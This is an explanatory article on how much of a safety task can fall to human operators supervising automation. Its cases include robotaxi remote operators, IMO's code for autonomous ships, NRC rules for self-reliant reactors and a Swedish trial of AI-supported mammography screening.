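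Critical requests are rare, but the company can mix simulated ones into ordinary shifts to give operators practice and count how many they miss. By the 3/n rule, 300 drills without a miss would support the claim that operators miss at most one in 100. A centre with 30 operators could run that many in ten weeks if each operator had one drill a week, whereas 300 real critical requests would take 30 million vehicle-hours to occur. The drills count as evidence only if operators can't tell them from real requests.

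### How many vehicles per operator

Suppose every request takes three minutes to handle. Each vehicle then occupies an operator for 0.0005 of the time. If a critical request counts as missed whenever nobody is free to take it, one operator can look after only five vehicles, because the other four keep the operator busy for 0.002 of the time. With 20 vehicles, the other 19 keep the operator busy for almost 0.01 of the time, which uses up nearly the whole allowance for all kinds of failure.

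Sharing the work helps a great deal. For two operators who can both answer any vehicle, a standard formula from telephone engineering gives:

**P(both busy) = (a² ÷ 2) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2)**

Here *a* is the number of other vehicles times 0.0005.

| Operators | Vehicles | Chance that nobody is free |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 0.002 |
| **1** | 20 | 0.0095 |
| **2, sharing all requests** | 40 | 0.0002 |
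| **2, sharing all requests** | 130 | 0.002 |

Two operators sharing 130 vehicles can cover them as well as one operator can cover five, but only if the vehicles need help independently of one another. In a power cut like the one that stranded robotaxis in San Francisco, all 130 could need help at once, and the last would wait more than three hours. The designer must therefore also require that each vehicle can wait safely through the longest plausible backlog.

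Three minutes may also be too short. Dix and colleagues cite a study in which people steering search-and-rescue robots spent 30% of their time working out what was going on around the robot. An operator who switches between vehicles has to do this again after every switch.

Giving each operator fewer vehicles isn't always safer. With five vehicles, an operator gets one request every 20 hours and a critical one about every 11 years, so attention and skill will suffer. If two operators had 65 vehicles each, each would get a request about every hour and a half. Designers have to balance practice against overload, and they can use drills to find the workload at which operators perform best.

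### When people can't meet the target

One solution is to have the vehicle stop safely on its own. If it succeeds in nine out of ten critical situations, the operator can miss one in ten of the rest and the system will still meet the target. If it succeeds in 29 out of 30, the operator can miss three in ten of the rest, and at 99 out of 100 the vehicle meets the target without any help. These success rates have to hold in critical situations, where the fault that caused the problem may also affect the stop.

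Stopping can also create a new danger. Thieme and colleagues describe how more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped on a San Francisco street in June 2022 and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them. That September, another stopped on the tram tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt, but a blocked road could delay an evacuation. Driving to a parking space first would have been better, although this requires more of the vehicle's functions to keep working.

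Designers can also limit the conditions in which the vehicles operate. Suppose fog accounts for a tenth of operating hours but 90% of critical requests. If the fleet stays parked in fog, critical requests fall to one in 900,000 hours, and the operator can be allowed to miss one in 11. However, the vehicles must detect fog reliably, and the company gives up a tenth of its business.

Shipping companies are considering something similar. In June 2026, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), four companies agreed to study an ore carrier whose bridge would be unmanned only in low-risk conditions, such as on the open ocean. Unlike a driver whose car suddenly reaches its limits, the crew know hours ahead when the ship will approach a coast, so an officer can return to the bridge in time, although a sudden fault in mid-ocean would still surprise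 them.

A third possibility is to give people more to do. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one large AI system with many small ones, each doing a job people can easily understand. The person sets priorities and decides which systems to use. To find suitable jobs, analysts break the work down into tasks and subtasks. Starting with the smallest, they check whether each has a clear purpose, whether people can follow how it produces its result, and whether it is a manageable size. If a subtask fails any of these checks, they try the next larger one.

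In railway control, finding all the trains that a blocked section will affect in the next hour would be a good task to automate, because a controller can check the result against the timetable. "Select the best rerouting strategy" would be a poor one, because it involves several trade-offs that the task description doesn't state.

Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system. Their claim that supervising autonomous AI normally exceeds human abilities is too sweeping. In the flight experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently. But the sessions lasted half an hour, and an active role is a sensible response to the loss of practice that Bainbridge described. An active role also takes more of the operator's time, so a designer who chooses it has to allow for fewer vehicles per person.

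### Is the control room as ready as the machine?

Engineers often rate new technology on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 (basic research) to 9 (deployment). This scale doesn't measure whether people can use the technology. In 2021, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published a matching scale of nine human readiness levels. Analysis on paper may be enough at the lower levels, but at higher levels people have to test the system in increasingly realistic conditions.

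A system's technology can be far ahead of its human readiness, as when a driverless vehicle has covered millions of miles but only its developers have tried the operator's screen. Boring warns that this can lead to expensive redesign, accidents or, in regulated industries, a refused licence. The reverse can happen when a company demonstrates an impressive control room but only simulates the automation behind it. This is less dangerous because the system can't be deployed until the automation is built.

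Boring proposes linking the human scale to error probabilities, so that a system must reach a lower error rate at each stage. Rare errors take too many trials to measure, so Boring would use human reliability analysis throughout development. The analysis would be used first to find likely errors, then to decide which parts of the design to improve, and finally to choose the hardest scenarios for tests with real operators.

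The proposal has only three broad stages so far, and its error rates come from nuclear power. A high readiness level can show that operators have tested a system thoroughly, but it can't replace the backward calculation, because whether one error in 100 is acceptable depends on how often the machine relies on them.

### Ships with a captain on shore

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, which has applied since 1 July. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) states that it covers ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version should follow by July 2030 and enter into force in 2032.

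Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, every ship has a human master who is responsible for it at all times. The master may work in a control centre on shore unless there are people on board. Remote operators need at least the same qualifications as seafarers, plus training in remote operation, and they should take part in testing the system before it is certified.

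Many of the code's provisions match the requirements in the vehicle example:

| Requirement | What the code asks for |
|---|---|
| **Warning time** | "Ample time" and enough information to understand the situation |
| **Displays** | If practicable, one alert per situation, sorted by ship, with its likely consequences |
| **Staffing** | A separate staffing document for each ship, and an approved plan for a centre that runs several |
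| **Overload** | A way to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation |
| **Safe state without help** | Tested fallback states, more than one if the risk assessment calls for it |

The code does not define "ample time" in seconds or set a maximum number of ships per operator. This is reasonable for a code that covers ships from coastal freighters to ore carriers. Two ships six nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 12 knots each, have 15 minutes before they meet, nine times the 100 seconds in the vehicle example. In a crowded harbour, they may have less than a minute. However, national authorities will have to set these numbers, and theirs could differ widely.

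The code lists adding a ship as a change that may require the approval to be reviewed. An authority that has approved a centre for one ship may need to review its assumptions when a second is added because, as the calculation for two operators shows, the risk that nobody is free doesn't rise in proportion to the number of ships. Emergencies make the problem worse because the code calls for dedicated people, including the master, to be able to take control of a ship until its emergency is over. If the same master is responsible for two other ships, somebody else has to take them over, and under the code a new master needs time to get to know a ship first. A centre with several ships therefore needs a spare master who already knows them.

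Under one provision of the code, operators should always be ready to take over from the automation "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody can take over without risk, because every person has some chance of failing. A designer who took the provision literally would set the human error probability to zero, as Boeing in effect did for the 737 MAX. The code also requires independent layers of protection, which limit the harm from this assumption, but an authority should still ask for the actual probability of human error.

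### Reactors that claim to need no operator

American nuclear regulators let designers take the opposite approach and give operators no credit at all. The NRC published new licensing rules for reactors on 30 March 2026, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. The rules divide plants into two classes, depending on whether they rely on people to bring an emergency under control. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026), from the online edition of US federal regulations, lists five conditions for a plant that doesn't:

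- It meets the safety limits without credit for any human action in response to an event.
- The risk assessment confirms this.
- The division of work between people and machines leaves no safety function dependent on a credited human action.
- Credible human errors can't disable the safety features, and nobody has to operate them by hand when equipment fails.
- No human action is important as an additional layer of protection.

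An analyst can check the first two conditions by setting the operators' failure probability to 1 and seeing whether the plant still meets its limits. The reactor in the feed-and-bleed example would fail this check because it relies on operators to cool the core when all the feedwater pumps stop. A reactor that cools itself by natural circulation might pass.

The fourth condition goes further than this test because it also covers harmful actions, which many fault trees leave out. The rule is therefore stricter about people than an ordinary analysis, but also fairer to plants that do rely on them. A company can't claim that its reactor is independent of people if staff could disable it by mistake.

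A plant that meets all five conditions still has operators. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, they work under a general licence instead of the individual licences that reactor operators traditionally need. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026) keeps individual licensing for all other plants and requires training for staff at both kinds of plant.

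The conditions concern what people do after something goes wrong. They give little information about how often things go wrong, which depends partly on the people who inspect pipes, calibrate sensors and notice odd noises. If a company took "self-reliant" to mean it could cut maintenance staff, the event frequencies in its risk assessment would no longer be correct.

### A reallocation tested on 106,000 women

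A Swedish breast-cancer screening trial is one of the few large randomised trials to compare two ways of dividing a safety task between people and machines. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. For half of the women in the trial, software first estimated the risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for screening with two radiologists, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI.

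The trial could measure misses because doctors later diagnosed many of the cancers that screening had overlooked. These "interval cancers", found between one screening and the next, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. When two radiologists read the images, screening found about 282 cancers for every 100 interval cancers. In an equally large group screened with AI, there would be roughly 363 cancers found by screening and 88 interval cancers. Screening with AI therefore found about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer turned up before the next screening. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

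Even so, this is better evidence than most designers have. It supports using a machine to decide where a second person is most useful, but not removing people, because at least one radiologist read every image. The task also suited the radiologists, who read mammograms every day and expect to, whereas the remote operator handles a critical request once in years.

### What to record in operation

Once the vehicles are on the road, the company can check the numbers in its calculation. It expected ten critical requests per million vehicle-hours. If reviewers find 30, the operators must miss no more than one in 300, instead of one in 100, and the company has to improve the vehicles, the control room or the safe stop.

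To count saves, the company needs to know what would have happened otherwise. For each critical request, the log should contain the sensor data, what the vehicle would have done without an answer, what the operator saw and answered, how long it took, and what the vehicle then did. Reviewers can replay the situation in simulation, once with the vehicle's own plan and once with the operator's answer:

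| | Vehicle's plan was safe | Vehicle's plan would have caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator's answer was safe** | No save | Human save |
| **Operator's answer would have caused harm** | Machine save, if the vehicle rejected the answer | Both failed |

The Austin robotaxi case belongs at the bottom left if the car would have kept waiting behind the school bus without an answer. However, the machine did not prevent the error in this case, because the car accepted the wrong answer.

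The table leaves out two kinds of event that never lead to a request. A vehicle may fail to detect a danger, so reviewers should also check a random sample of ordinary driving for requests it should have made. People may also prevent the danger, for example when a supervisor keeps the fleet away from a flooded road. The company can record such decisions and the reasons for them. To measure their effect, it could randomly vary staffing between comparable groups of vehicles, as the Swedish researchers did with the reading of mammograms, and compare how often each group gets into a critical situation. The vehicles' own protection would have to be good enough to make this safe.

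Under IMO's code, logs should allow investigators to reconstruct the whole operation, including automated decisions and remote control. But companies have to keep them for only 30 days. At the rate in the vehicle example, a ship in constant use would have one critical request in about 11 years, so companies should keep records of these events much longer.

The voluntary period gives shipping a chance to collect this evidence. The U.S. Coast Guard expects IMO to decide in December 2026 how countries will submit data on the code's use, so that IMO can amend the code where the evidence shows a need. If countries report only accidents and failures, IMO's record will be as one-sided as aviation's. IMO also needs the hours sailed, the number of requests, and the cases in which a person or the machine prevented harm.
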